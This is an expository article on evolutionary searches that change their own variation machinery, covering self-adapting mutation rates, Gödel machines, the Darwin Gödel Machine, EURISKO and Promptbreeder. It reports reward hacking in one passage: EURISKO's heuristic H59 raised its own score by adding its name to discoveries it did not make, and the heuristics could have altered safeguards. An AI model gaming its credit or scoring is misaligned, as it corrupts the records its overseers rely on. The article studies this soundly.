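# Evolving the source of variation: AI agents and prompts that rewrite what improves them

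## How a search can change its own source of variation

An evolutionary search looks for good solutions to a problem by repeated variation and selection. It starts from one or more candidate solutions, which may be lists of numbers, pieces of text or computer programs. Some process alters the candidates to make new ones, a scoring function rates the results, and a selection rule determines which of them become parents for the next round, or generation. Nobody needs to know in advance what a good solution looks like, as long as there is a way to score one.

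Older evolutionary programs mostly varied candidates blindly, by changing a symbol at random or splicing two candidates together. Researchers now often use a large language model to make the changes. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, uses a large language model to modify some of them, scores the new programs and feeds the better ones back to the model as parents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contrasts the model's changes with "random character flips". The model reads the parent program and any advice from the human user, then writes a modification that follows the program's logic.

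A search's variation machinery is whatever produces new candidates, such as a mutation rate, an instruction to a language model, or the code an AI agent uses to edit other agents. People usually design this machinery and leave it fixed. In a smaller group of systems, the search also changes the machinery, so it could get better at making improvements as it runs.

### What stays fixed and what can change

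The language model in these systems is normally frozen, meaning that the search never updates its weights, the numerical values set by training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that in AlphaEvolve, for example, discovery takes place entirely while the model is running, with no training on the target problem. A search can still change the scaffold (called the harness in some papers), which consists of the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the code that decides when to call the model. The scaffold turns a model that only answers prompts into an agent, which takes actions, reads the results and continues until it finishes a task.

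The outer loop is the procedure that picks parents, runs the evaluations and decides which variants to keep. Many outer loops pick parents from an archive of earlier candidates. People write the outer loop, and the candidates usually cannot change it. For example, *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that in methods like AlphaEvolve, the model only proposes candidates inside a search loop that people designed.

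In the simplest design, the source of variation is fixed, with the same frozen model working from the same standing instructions in every round. Later proposals may still be better than early ones, but only because the model has better parents and more results to work from.

Variation machinery can also be inherited, so that each candidate carries its own copy and the copies differ. *Promptbreeder* (2023) describes a search of this kind over task-prompts, the instructions that a language model receives for solving a task. To vary a task-prompt P, the system joins it to a mutation-prompt M, an instruction on how to rewrite task-prompts, and gives both to the model:

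P′ = LLM(M + P)

A mutation-prompt might ask for a shorter version, or for one that a child could follow. The system also varies the mutation-prompts, with the help of a further instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Hyper-mutation means producing a new mutation-prompt, either from an old one or from scratch. Promptbreeder groups each mutation-prompt with particular task-prompts in a "unit of evolution", and selection keeps or discards the unit as a whole.

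In a self-editing design, the candidate edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a frozen model to read, write and run code. A parent agent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and builds it into its own codebase to produce a child. If the feature is a better tool for editing files, the child can use that tool to make its own edits. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system, ADAS, in which a fixed meta agent produces and modifies separate task agents, which solve the scored tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one program does both jobs, but the agents cannot change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the model's weights.

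### Selection at one remove

The scoring function in these searches rates a task-prompt by how well the model performs a task with it, such as answering a set of arithmetic questions. A mutation-prompt isn't used to answer questions, so it has no score of its own and survives only if the task-prompts it helped to write do well. *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* explains that biologists call this kind of selective bias second-order, to distinguish it from selection that depends directly on fitness.

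The closest biological parallel to an inherited mutation-prompt is a mutator, a gene variant that raises the mutation rate across the whole genome. A mutator generally doesn't benefit its carrier directly. It spreads by hitchhiking, which means that it makes a beneficial mutation in the same genome more likely and then becomes more common along with that mutation. This works only while the two are inherited together, as they are in organisms that reproduce asexually. Promptbreeder gets the same effect by keeping each mutation-prompt in one unit with the task-prompts it modifies.

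Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, tested this kind of selection in simulated populations of ten million microbes, where mutators mutated 100 times as fast as the rest. A single mutator took over the population with probability 0.00056. A variant with no effect would have had a chance of one in ten million, so selection favoured the mutator by a factor of several thousand, yet the mutator still died out in more than 99.9% of runs. Raynes and Weinreich argue that earlier laboratory studies, with only a few populations at each starting frequency, had mistaken such chance losses for selection against rare mutators. Searches over prompts and agents are far smaller and are seldom repeated many times, so they can easily lose a superior mutation-prompt by chance, and can also keep a mediocre one that happens to be paired with a lucky task-prompt.

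*Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that biologists still debate whether second-order selection tunes mutation rates to useful values. There is better evidence that it can act on evolvability, the capacity to produce improved descendants. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reviews a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene. The sequence mutated readily and reversibly, which let the bacteria keep switching. Survival in this experiment depended on the ability to change. An unchanging benchmark selects for that ability much less strongly, because a candidate can score well even if its descendants are poor.

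Zhang and colleagues narrow this gap by using coding tasks as their benchmark. An agent that edits its own code is also doing a coding task, so they take a higher score as evidence that the agent is better at modifying itself. They call this a key assumption of the method.

### The Gödel machine, and why testing replaced proof

The name of their system refers to a much older proposal. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, on condition that it first proves the rewrite beneficial. The program, p, has two parts at the outset: a problem solver that deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher has a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the program p itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.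 The searcher works systematically through programs that generate proofs. It is looking for a rewriting program, which Schmidhuber names *switchprog*, together with a proof of a "target theorem". In simplified notation the theorem reads:

u(run *switchprog* now) > u(keep p and go on searching)

Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything in p, the proof searcher included.

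The right-hand side of the inequality makes the scheme unusual. Continuing to search keeps open every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states this result, relative to the given utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent. The comparison also accounts for a rewrite's effect on later self-modification. A rewrite that brought quick rewards but damaged the proof searcher would pass only if the rewards outweighed the damage over the machine's whole remaining life.

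But the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness results mean that it can never prove some true statements, and with limited time it will also miss many provable ones. Schmidhuber replies that some useful proofs should be easy. The machine only has to show which utility is greater, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher will clearly save more time than the brief installation takes.

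Few changes to a modern agent are that clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a software-testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the difficulty lies in obtaining a usable formal model of a complex learning system and then proving something about it. Uncertainty alone does not rule out proof, since the axioms can include probabilities. But for an agent built on a language model, the axioms would have to specify how the network's weights respond to altered instructions on tasks that nobody has yet posed, and a more powerful theorem prover would not supply those axioms.

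Practical systems therefore make the change and observe the results. Schmidhuber had already done this before 2003, with a "success-story algorithm" that undid any self-modification not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent on a coding benchmark.

Tests are sometimes wrong, and the errors add up over a long run. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each over the settings of a numerical program, adopting any change that looked better on eight paired test tasks. In 76.5% of the searches, at least one adopted change was not an improvement. Their remedy is to set an error budget of δ for the whole run and allot δ/[k(k+1)] to the k-th attempted change. These shares never add up to more than δ, so if each test is valid, the probability of ever adopting a non-improvement stays below δ. The standard of evidence gets stricter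 with every attempt, so testing takes more work. The guarantee covers only the score under test. It does not compare the search's whole future with the change to its future without it, as the target theorem requires.

### Telling a better improver from a better product

A system that passes its tests may have become better at its tasks without becoming any better at improving. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates three questions: whether the system acts better, whether its new learning procedure produces better learning, and whether an improved improver then improves itself. Benchmark scores from an ordinary run are evidence only about the first question, and sometimes not even about that. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed a loop that scores 99 proposals, none of them better than the starting system, and accepts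 each one that beats the current best on a noisy test. On average, the loop accepts about four proposals and its reported score rises by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

Even accurate scores do not show whether the improver is getting better, because benchmarks have a ceiling. If an agent solves 20% of its tasks and an unchanging improver removes half of the remaining failures in each round, the agent's score rises to 60%, 80% and 90%, with gains of 40, 20 and 10 points. If the improver gets better and removes 50%, then 60%, then 70% of the remaining failures, the score rises to 60%, 84% and about 95%, and the gains still shrink, from 40 points to 24 to 11. An unchanged improver can also produce growing gains if it moves from an agent that is hard to improve to one that is easy.

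Chen and colleagues define g(s, I) as the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a given budget. A run provides data on g only for the pairs that occur in it, such as the first improver with the first system and the tenth improver with the tenth system. If each system is paired with exactly one improver, no amount of this data can separate the improver's effect from the system's.

A swap test gets around this problem by pairing an improver with an agent it never worked on during the run. An early and a late improver get the same starting agent, task and budget, and the experimenter compares the agents they produce. If the agent edits itself, the experimenter gives the late agent the early agent's code to work on. Chen and colleagues cite such a test of a system called MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of one released system, then had the original improver work on one and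 the updated improver on the other. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

Such tests are rare. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and claim a better improver. Of these, 23 report a comparison, but only four ran a swap test with a matched budget. A common substitute is to run the search twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen. This shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the run, but the two searches soon produce different agents, so the improvers aren't tested on the same starting agent.

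### Compounding and stalling

A single swap test can show that a late improver is better than an early one, but not that improvement is speeding up. To see why, we can compare two searches over three rounds, defining an improver's quality as the chance that a mutation it proposes will help, measured on the same starting agent each time.

| Search | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Successive gains |
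|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Stalling | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.05, 0.025 |

Returns compound when each round of self-modification raises the improver's quality by at least as much as the round before. The upper search does this, but it can't continue forever because quality is a probability and can't exceed 1, so anyone claiming that returns compound has to specify which rounds they mean. A search stalls when these gains shrink towards zero. If the gains in the lower search keep halving, its improver's quality will approach 0.20 but never exceed it.

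The late improver does better in a swap test between round 1 and round 3 in both searches. With 100 mutations each, the early improver would find about 10 that help, while the late improver would find 40 in the compounding search and 17 or 18 in the stalling one. Neither margin shows whether most of the gain came in the first step or the second. Finding that out requires testing the round 2 improver from the same start.

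Stalling is also much harder to measure. By the standard sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), distinguishing a success rate of 0.40 from one of 0.20 takes about 80 mutations per improver, while distinguishing 0.175 from 0.15 takes about 3,400. The Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80 new agents in a run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an inconclusive result from a swap test with three runs of 50 steps for each improver.

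## Early cases: self-adapting mutation rates and EURISKO

Researchers let searches change how they generate variation decades before large language models existed. In the simplest cases, the search changes a single number. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at the Technical University of Berlin in the 1960s, developed evolution strategies, a family of methods that adjust a list of numbers, such as the diameters of a nozzle at points along its length. The first version changed all the numbers at random, mostly by a little, and kept the new set unless it performed worse. The step size, σ, is the typical size of those changes.

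Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, explain why a search needs different step sizes at different times. On a smooth problem, about half of all very small steps are improvements, but each gains almost nothing. Very large steps hardly ever help. The useful range shifts as the search gets closer to its goal, so a search with a fixed step size σ makes good progress at first and then becomes very slow. Rechenberg's remedy was an external rule that raises σ when more than one in five mutations succeeds and lowers it when fewer do. One fifth was a compromise between the optimal success rates for two test problems, about 0.27 and 0.18.

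### A step size for every candidate

In a self-adapting evolution strategy, each candidate carries its own step size, and its offspring inherit that step size with a random change:

σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N(0,1))

N(0,1) is a random draw from the standard bell curve, and τ controls how much step sizes vary between parent and child. Because the change is a multiplication, σ stays positive and is as likely to double as to halve. The search then uses the new step size to change the candidate's numbers, with a fresh draw for each:

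y′ = y + σ′ · N(0,1)

The search has to change the step size σ before using it to create a child, so that the child's score reflects the step size it will pass on. If the search changed σ afterward, the child would pass on a different step size from the one that selection acted on.

Suppose that there is only one number, y, and the goal is to bring it to 0. The parent has y = 10 and σ = 1, and τ is 1. It produces four children:

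| Child | Draw for σ | New step size | Draw for y | New y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| B | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 9.4 |
| C | +0.4 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 10.7 |
| D | −1.1 | 0.33 | −0.8 | 9.7 |

Child A is closest to 0 and becomes the next parent, so the next step sizes will scatter around 3 instead of 1. Child B had the better draw for y, but its small step size made the resulting move small. The larger step size is not scored directly, but spreads because the child it helped produce is selected.

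Child A was also lucky, since a draw of +1.0 would have put it at 13, and selection would have eliminated it along with its step size. Once y reaches 0.5, only about 13% of steps drawn with a step size of 3 land closer to 0, compared with about 50% for a step size of 0.3, so candidates with smaller step sizes tend to take over.

Schwefel noticed that the first version with several parents tended to reduce its step sizes whether or not this was appropriate. Small steps succeed more often, so selection favors them when each parent has few offspring. He therefore had each parent produce a surplus of offspring, and in one version discarded all the parents after every generation, however good they were. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) later proved that self-adaptation reliably settles on a suitable mutation rate on a simple function with a single peak, provided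 that offspring rarely switch to a different rate.

### Why evolved mutation rates end up too low

Harder problems have many peaks, separated by valleys of worse solutions. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied such a problem with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. Each rewarded logic function a program could perform doubled its speed, so it reproduced faster.

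Clune and colleagues first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 populations at each rate and about 15,000 generations per run. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let each program inherit its own mutation rate, with small random changes, and started populations at a rate of either 10 or 0.001. In the populations that started at 10, the rate fell to the best rate and then continued to fall. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed below a hundredth of the best rate.

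Populations with evolving mutation rates ended up far less fit than populations held at the best rate. On a scale where each point is a factor of ten in fitness, they averaged 4.61 when the rate started high and 1.23 when it started low, compared with 14.45 at the best fixed rate. Clune and colleagues also varied the ancestor, the environment, and the size and frequency of changes in the mutation rate, and the evolved rates were too low every time.

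To find out why, they set two types of program against each other, identical except that one mutated at the best long-term rate and the other never mutated. The type that never mutated drove the other extinct in all 50 contests, in fewer than 40 generations. At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy of its parent, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Mutations therefore harm a lineage in every generation but benefit it only when a rare mutant reaches a higher fitness peak, and the lineage may be extinct by then.

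Clune and colleagues tested this explanation on simpler landscapes, where they could set the width of the valley between two peaks. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved nearly the best rate and did slightly better than any constant rate. With wider valleys, the best rate went up but the evolved rate went down. In one set of 250 contests, a type with the best rate, 0.24, competed against a type with a rate of 0.06. When all the programs started on the lower peak, the low-rate type took over 24 times. When the experimenters placed a single high-rate program on the far side of the valley, so that there was no wait for a crossing, the low-rate type never took over.

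The high-rate type still won most of these contests, 149 of the 250 even with the wait. But a long run repeats the contest many times, and each fall in the mutation rate makes the next crossing rarer, which gives still lower rates more time to spread. In this case, the feedback between the search and its source of variation drove the mutation rate down, and the search stalled.

Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, responded with a method that assigns each mutation rate to a group of candidates and scores the rate by the best change in that group. If a rate makes nine offspring worse by 1 point and a tenth better by 3, the average change is −0.6, so averaging would favor a rate of zero, which changes nothing, but this method scores the rate at 3. On standard test functions, including rugged ones, the method beat nearly all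 its rivals and chose rates close to those picked by a computationally intensive search 100 generations ahead. It needs a group of offspring for each rate, and if the scores are noisy, the best result in a group may just be the luckiest. It also doesn't reward a change that makes a candidate worse now but leads to something better later.

Another remedy is to wait longer before judging. Beyer and Schwefel describe nested evolution strategies, in which several populations evolve separately for a number of generations before an outer search compares them and keeps the best. The bacterial experiment by Barnett and colleagues worked similarly, since any lineage that failed to make a switch went extinct, according to ESPCI Paris - PSL's *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* reports that the DNA sequence that evolved in the experiment mutated up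 to 10,000 times as fast as the original. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a much later system, applies the same principle to coding agents by judging them on their descendants.

Second-order selection can act only on effects that appear in the comparison that decides what survives. If that comparison covers one generation of offspring, it will tend to favour variation machinery that makes safe changes, even where bolder ones would lead to much greater improvement over later generations.

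### EURISKO: heuristics that edit heuristics

A mutation rate can only go up or down. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to improve heuristics, or rules of thumb, which can change in many more ways. His program AM used heuristics to modify mathematical concepts and look for interesting new ones. AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and Lenat blames its eventual failure on this in *EURISKO* (1983). AM's successor, the program EURISKO, could modify heuristics too.

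EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit", a record divided into named slots. Heuristics were units too, with slots for the conditions under which they applied, the actions to take, and their Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. The program adjusted Worth based on results and, other things being equal, preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. Unlike a step size, a heuristic therefore had an explicit score, but that score depended on the program's own records of what the heuristic had achieved.

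Because heuristics were ordinary units, EURISKO could apply them to one another. In one case that Lenat traces, it applied a heuristic for generalizing any operator with a long record of success to another heuristic, labelled H12. One of H12's conditions joined several tests with AND, and the program made a copy with OR instead. The copy passed its preliminary check much more often than H12 but was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It tried these out, recorded how they performed, and made two permanent. EURISKO had changed how it modified heuristics, much as Promptbreeder later revised its mutation-prompts.

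EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles between fleets, looked for differences between winner and loser, and turned them into design rules. It changed the fleets at random at first, but the design rules soon began to guide its changes. Most players entered the 1981 national tournament with about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers changed the rules to close the loopholes the fleet had exploited, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

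Lenat reports that most of the general heuristics from the first year still held under the new rules. This is some evidence that EURISKO had become better at designing fleets, rather than just finding one good fleet. But he did not run a swap test, which would have compared copies of the program with and without those heuristics under the new rules. He also steered the search. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

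Progress was slow in other domains. About 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Testing a heuristic took roughly ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. Lenat had also let EURISKO modify its own control code, which "always resulted in bugs".

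His main explanation is about how the program stored its heuristics. AM had worked by altering short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small alteration to the code for one concept often produced the code for another meaningful concept. It was a less natural fit for heuristics, whose conditions and actions were large blocks of code, some more than a page long. Almost any alteration made them useless. Over six years, Lenat and later EURISKO itself divided these blocks among many specialized slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Alterations then began to produce useful heuristics. On this account, much of the improvement in EURISKO's ability to generate useful variations came from a person redesigning how its heuristics were stored.

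Lenat conceded that his explanation was partly circular, because he had derived it from the same successes and failures it was meant to explain. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made the related criticism that nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused AM's successes and failures.

### Credit without discovery

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth close to the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. After monitoring it, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Blocking this was difficult because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat's solution was to set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

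When selection acts on the mechanisms that produce variation, it favors those that get credit for good results, even if they did nothing to produce them. Evolution strategies have a milder form of this problem, since a poor step size can survive if the child that carries it turns out well by luck. Such luck tends to even out over enough generations, but H59's advantage would have lasted through any number of trials, because it could add its name to each good conjecture that another heuristic made.

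## Promptbreeder: mutation-prompts that are themselves mutated

EURISKO's heuristics were hard to vary because almost any change to their code broke them. A language model can follow instructions written in ordinary English, which usually still make sense after some rewording. In *Promptbreeder*, Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this by having a model rewrite both task-prompts and mutation-prompts.

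Earlier prompt searches kept the rewriting instruction fixed. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) prompted a model for "a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". Its developers found that quality seemed to level off after three rounds, and stopped repeating the process. OPRO and EvoPrompt appeared at about the same time as Promptbreeder. OPRO used a single, more elaborate instruction. EvoPrompt borrowed its operators from two standard evolutionary methods, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025). It used fixed wording to request either a combination of parts of two parent prompts or a change based on the difference between them.

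Fernando and colleagues present Promptbreeder as a solution to APE's diminishing returns. They hoped that a more diverse population and mutation-prompts that could change during the run would help the search keep finding better prompts.

### One tournament, step by step

Promptbreeder's unit of evolution usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives a question with the first task-prompt and writes some working, then receives that working with the second task-prompt and gives its answer. In the "few-shot" version, the unit also contains two or three worked examples, which the model sees before the question.

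The system creates its starting task-prompts by joining a short problem description to a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", then asking the model to continue. Fernando and colleagues wrote the 56 mutation-prompts and 39 thinking styles it draws from. Some are sensible, such as a request to break the problem into parts, while others are meant to add variety, such as "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"

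The population has 50 units. In each tournament, the system picks two at random and compares their fitness, which is the share of correct answers on 100 questions drawn from the training set. It then replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner.

The steps below follow one tournament that uses first-order hyper-mutation, in which the model rewrites an existing mutation-prompt. The prompts all come from *Promptbreeder*, but the scores and the links between the prompts are invented. Each unit has two task-prompts, and the example follows only one of them.

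1. The system picks two units. Unit A has the task-prompt "Generate the answer to a word problem and write it as a number". Unit B has "Draw a diagram representing the problem".
2. The model gets 68 of 100 questions right with A's prompts and 61 right with B's, so the system copies A.
3. A's mutation-prompt, M, asks the model to explain the instruction as a good teacher would explain it to a child. The system puts the hyper-mutation prompt H in front of it: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The model replies with a new mutation-prompt, M′: "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child".
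4. The system puts M′ in front of A's task-prompt, and the model returns a new task-prompt, P′: "Solve the math problem".
5. The copy, which now contains P′ and M′, replaces unit B. Unit A stays in the population unchanged.

Steps 3 and 4 compute M′ = LLM(H + M) and P′ = LLM(M′ + P). The system uses the new mutation-prompt immediately, for the same reason that evolution strategies change a step size before using it.

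A zero-order hyper-mutation replaces step 3. The model receives the problem description and a random thinking style, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and writes a new mutation-prompt without using A's. The system then applies the new mutation-prompt to A's task-prompt as before to produce the child.

Luck strongly influences these tournaments. At an accuracy of about 80%, a score on 100 random questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a unit that is really 3 points worse than its opponent will win about 30% of the time. Fernando and colleagues considered scoring every unit on the same small set of questions, which would have reduced the noise, but worried that the resulting prompts would do worse on new questions.

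### The other operators

The system chooses at random, with equal probability, among what *Promptbreeder* counts as nine mutation operators. Eight of the procedures it describes write new task-prompts:

| Operator | What the model receives | Role of the inherited mutation-prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order prompt generation | The problem description and the words "A list of 100 hints:" | None |
| First-order prompt generation | The mutation-prompt and the parent task-prompt | Used as it is |
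| Estimation of distribution | Task-prompts from the population in random order, without near-duplicates | None |
| Rank and index | The same kind of list, ordered from worst to best | Used as a heading |
| Lineage-based | The best earlier prompts in the unit's line of descent | None |
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | A mutation-prompt written from scratch, and the parent task-prompt | Discarded |
| First-order hyper-mutation | A rewritten mutation-prompt, and the parent task-prompt | Rewritten, then used |
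| Lamarckian | Working that led to correct answers, with a request to guess the instruction | None |

Promptbreeder also has two procedures for exchanging material. Crossover has a 10% chance of following any other mutation, and it replaces a task-prompt with one from a different unit. Context shuffling replaces the worked examples in few-shot units.

The inherited mutation-prompt influences the new task-prompt in only three of the eight rows. In the other five, a child's performance can be unrelated to the mutation-prompt it carries. Crossover further weakens the link between a mutation-prompt and its unit's performance, because it moves task-prompts between units but leaves mutation-prompts where they are. Second-order selection, which acts on the mutation-prompts, depends on this link and is therefore probably weak.

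Promptbreeder's sampling temperature is also self-adapting and works much like a step size. It controls how random the model's wording is when it writes new prompts. The temperature starts between 1 and 2, and the system shifts it by up to 0.2 in either direction each time it copies a unit.

### Results with a 2023 model

Fernando and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023 that is now outdated. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% without worked examples. The best prompts from OPRO and APE reached 80.2% and 77.9% with the same model. OPRO's prompt was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", while Promptbreeder's was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. On ETHOS, a hate-speech classification task, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line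 handwritten prompt.

For the version of *Promptbreeder* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, Fernando and colleagues added a baseline of 2,000 prompts generated with the starting procedure alone, without evolution. The baseline scored 65.5% on GSM8K, so evolution added 18.4 points. On the other seven reasoning benchmarks, evolution added between 0.3 and 4.3 points. But the baseline leaves out selection and all the mutation operators at once, so it does not isolate the contribution of the changing mutation-prompts.

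The search also recovered only partly from a bad start. When Fernando and colleagues replaced the GSM8K problem description with "Write some text", accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.6% over 2,500 evaluations. With "Write a poem", it rose from 33.8% to 57.7%. Both runs used the full set of operators, including hyper-mutation, and ended far below 83.9%.

In few-shot runs, the worked examples had so much influence that the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. After 2,400 mutations on one arithmetic benchmark, a unit's first task-prompt consisted of two dates. If the wording of a task-prompt hardly affects the score, selection can't favor the mutation-prompts that produce better wording.

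### Whether the mutation-prompts improved

*Promptbreeder* reports that on GSM8K, zero-order hyper-mutation produced a child that scored higher than its parent 42% of the time. The rate was 26% for lineage-based mutation, 23% for first-order hyper-mutation and 12% for direct mutation, which does not change the mutation-prompt. The Lamarckian operator had the lowest rate, 6.3%. Fernando and colleagues conclude from these figures that all the operators matter, including those that make the system self-referential.

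But the most successful operator, zero-order hyper-mutation, uses nothing the search has learned. It writes each mutation-prompt from the same problem description, list of thinking styles and frozen model, so it works the same way at the end of a run as at the start. Its high success rate is a good reason to include it, but isn't evidence that the search is getting better at improving prompts.

First-order hyper-mutation does build on an inherited mutation-prompt, so its lead over direct mutation is more relevant. That lead may be smaller than it looks, because the paper reports a single success rate, 12%, for direct mutation, which has two operators. One operator uses the phrase "A list of 100 hints", which has a success rate of 3.4% in a separate table. If the 12% is an average over both operators and they ran equally often, the other would have succeeded about 20% of the time, close to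 the 23% for first-order hyper-mutation.

Noise makes all these percentages harder to interpret. Suppose the system scores parent and child on separate sets of 100 questions. An exact copy of the parent would then score higher almost half the time by luck, or somewhat less often if the parent was selected because of a lucky score. An operator that barely changes a prompt could therefore have a higher success rate than one that makes bold changes, most of them harmful but a few very good. Clune and colleagues found the same bias toward safety when they let mutation rates evolve.

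The mutation-prompts themselves provide more direct evidence. *Promptbreeder* lists the six most successful ones from a GSM8K run, scored by how often they led to a better task-prompt:

| Evolved mutation-prompt | Success rate | Closest text written by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | The hyper-mutation prompt H |
| Simplify the instruction by splitting it into separate sentences | 17.8% | No close match |
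| Explain the instruction as a good teacher would to a child | 16.2% | A mutation-prompt on the starting list |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Similar in idea to the one above |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | The zero-order prompt "A list of 100 hints:" |
| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The same |

Four of the six nearly repeat text that the researchers had supplied. The best of them matches H apart from the spelling of "summarise". The model may sometimes have copied H into its reply when asked to apply it, and selection may then have kept the copy because it worked well. If so, the search found a good use for an existing instruction without inventing a better one. Only the two "simplify" prompts seem new, and both had lower success rates than the near-copy of H.

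There was also little time for returns to compound, which requires a long series of rewrites, each building on the last. A run of 2,000 evaluations contains about 1,000 tournaments, each of which replaces one unit in 50, so a typical final unit's line of descent would include roughly 20 mutations. With nine equally likely operators, about two of these would be first-order hyper-mutations. About two more would be zero-order hyper-mutations, which discard any progress made by earlier rewrites.

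A straightforward swap test would apply the mutation-prompts from the first and last generations to the same task-prompts and score the resulting prompts on the same questions. *Promptbreeder* reports no such test, and its success rates do not distinguish between early and late uses of a mutation-prompt.

### What happens without hyper-mutation

The closest substitute is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the result with the full system. Fernando and colleagues ran four ablations on eight datasets, using a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. In one, they replaced both hyper-mutation operators with direct mutation. The figures below are changes in the population's mean fitness over the whole run, in percentage points:

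| Component removed | Average change | Worst and best dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-mutation | −3.3 | −16.4 to +1.8 |
| Lamarckian mutation | −3.6 | −8.1 to −0.3 |
| Varied starting task-prompts | −8.7 | −13.7 to −2.4 |
| Varied starting mutation-prompts | −1.5 | −12.1 to +4.8 |

Removing hyper-mutation lowered fitness on seven of the eight datasets. Fitness fell by 16.4 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and by an average of 1.5 points across the other seven datasets. The varied starting task-prompts, which come from fixed lists that the researchers wrote before the run, mattered far more.

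In the ablation in the last row of the table, every unit started with H as its mutation-prompt instead of a random choice from the list of 56. Fitness on GSM8K rose by 4.8 points, so on that benchmark one good handwritten instruction was a better starting point than a varied collection. This result is consistent with the appearance of a near-copy of H in the list of successful mutation-prompts.

These experiments don't show whether the mutation-prompts kept improving. The ablation removes both kinds of hyper-mutation, so the entire benefit could come from the zero-order kind, which doesn't accumulate. Mean fitness over a whole run could also be high because of either a fast start or a good finish. The runs were short. By the same rough count as before, each line of descent would have contained about one first-order hyper-mutation. The results give a single figure for each dataset and ablation,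 without error bars, and the scores are noisy enough that a difference of a point or two is hard to interpret.

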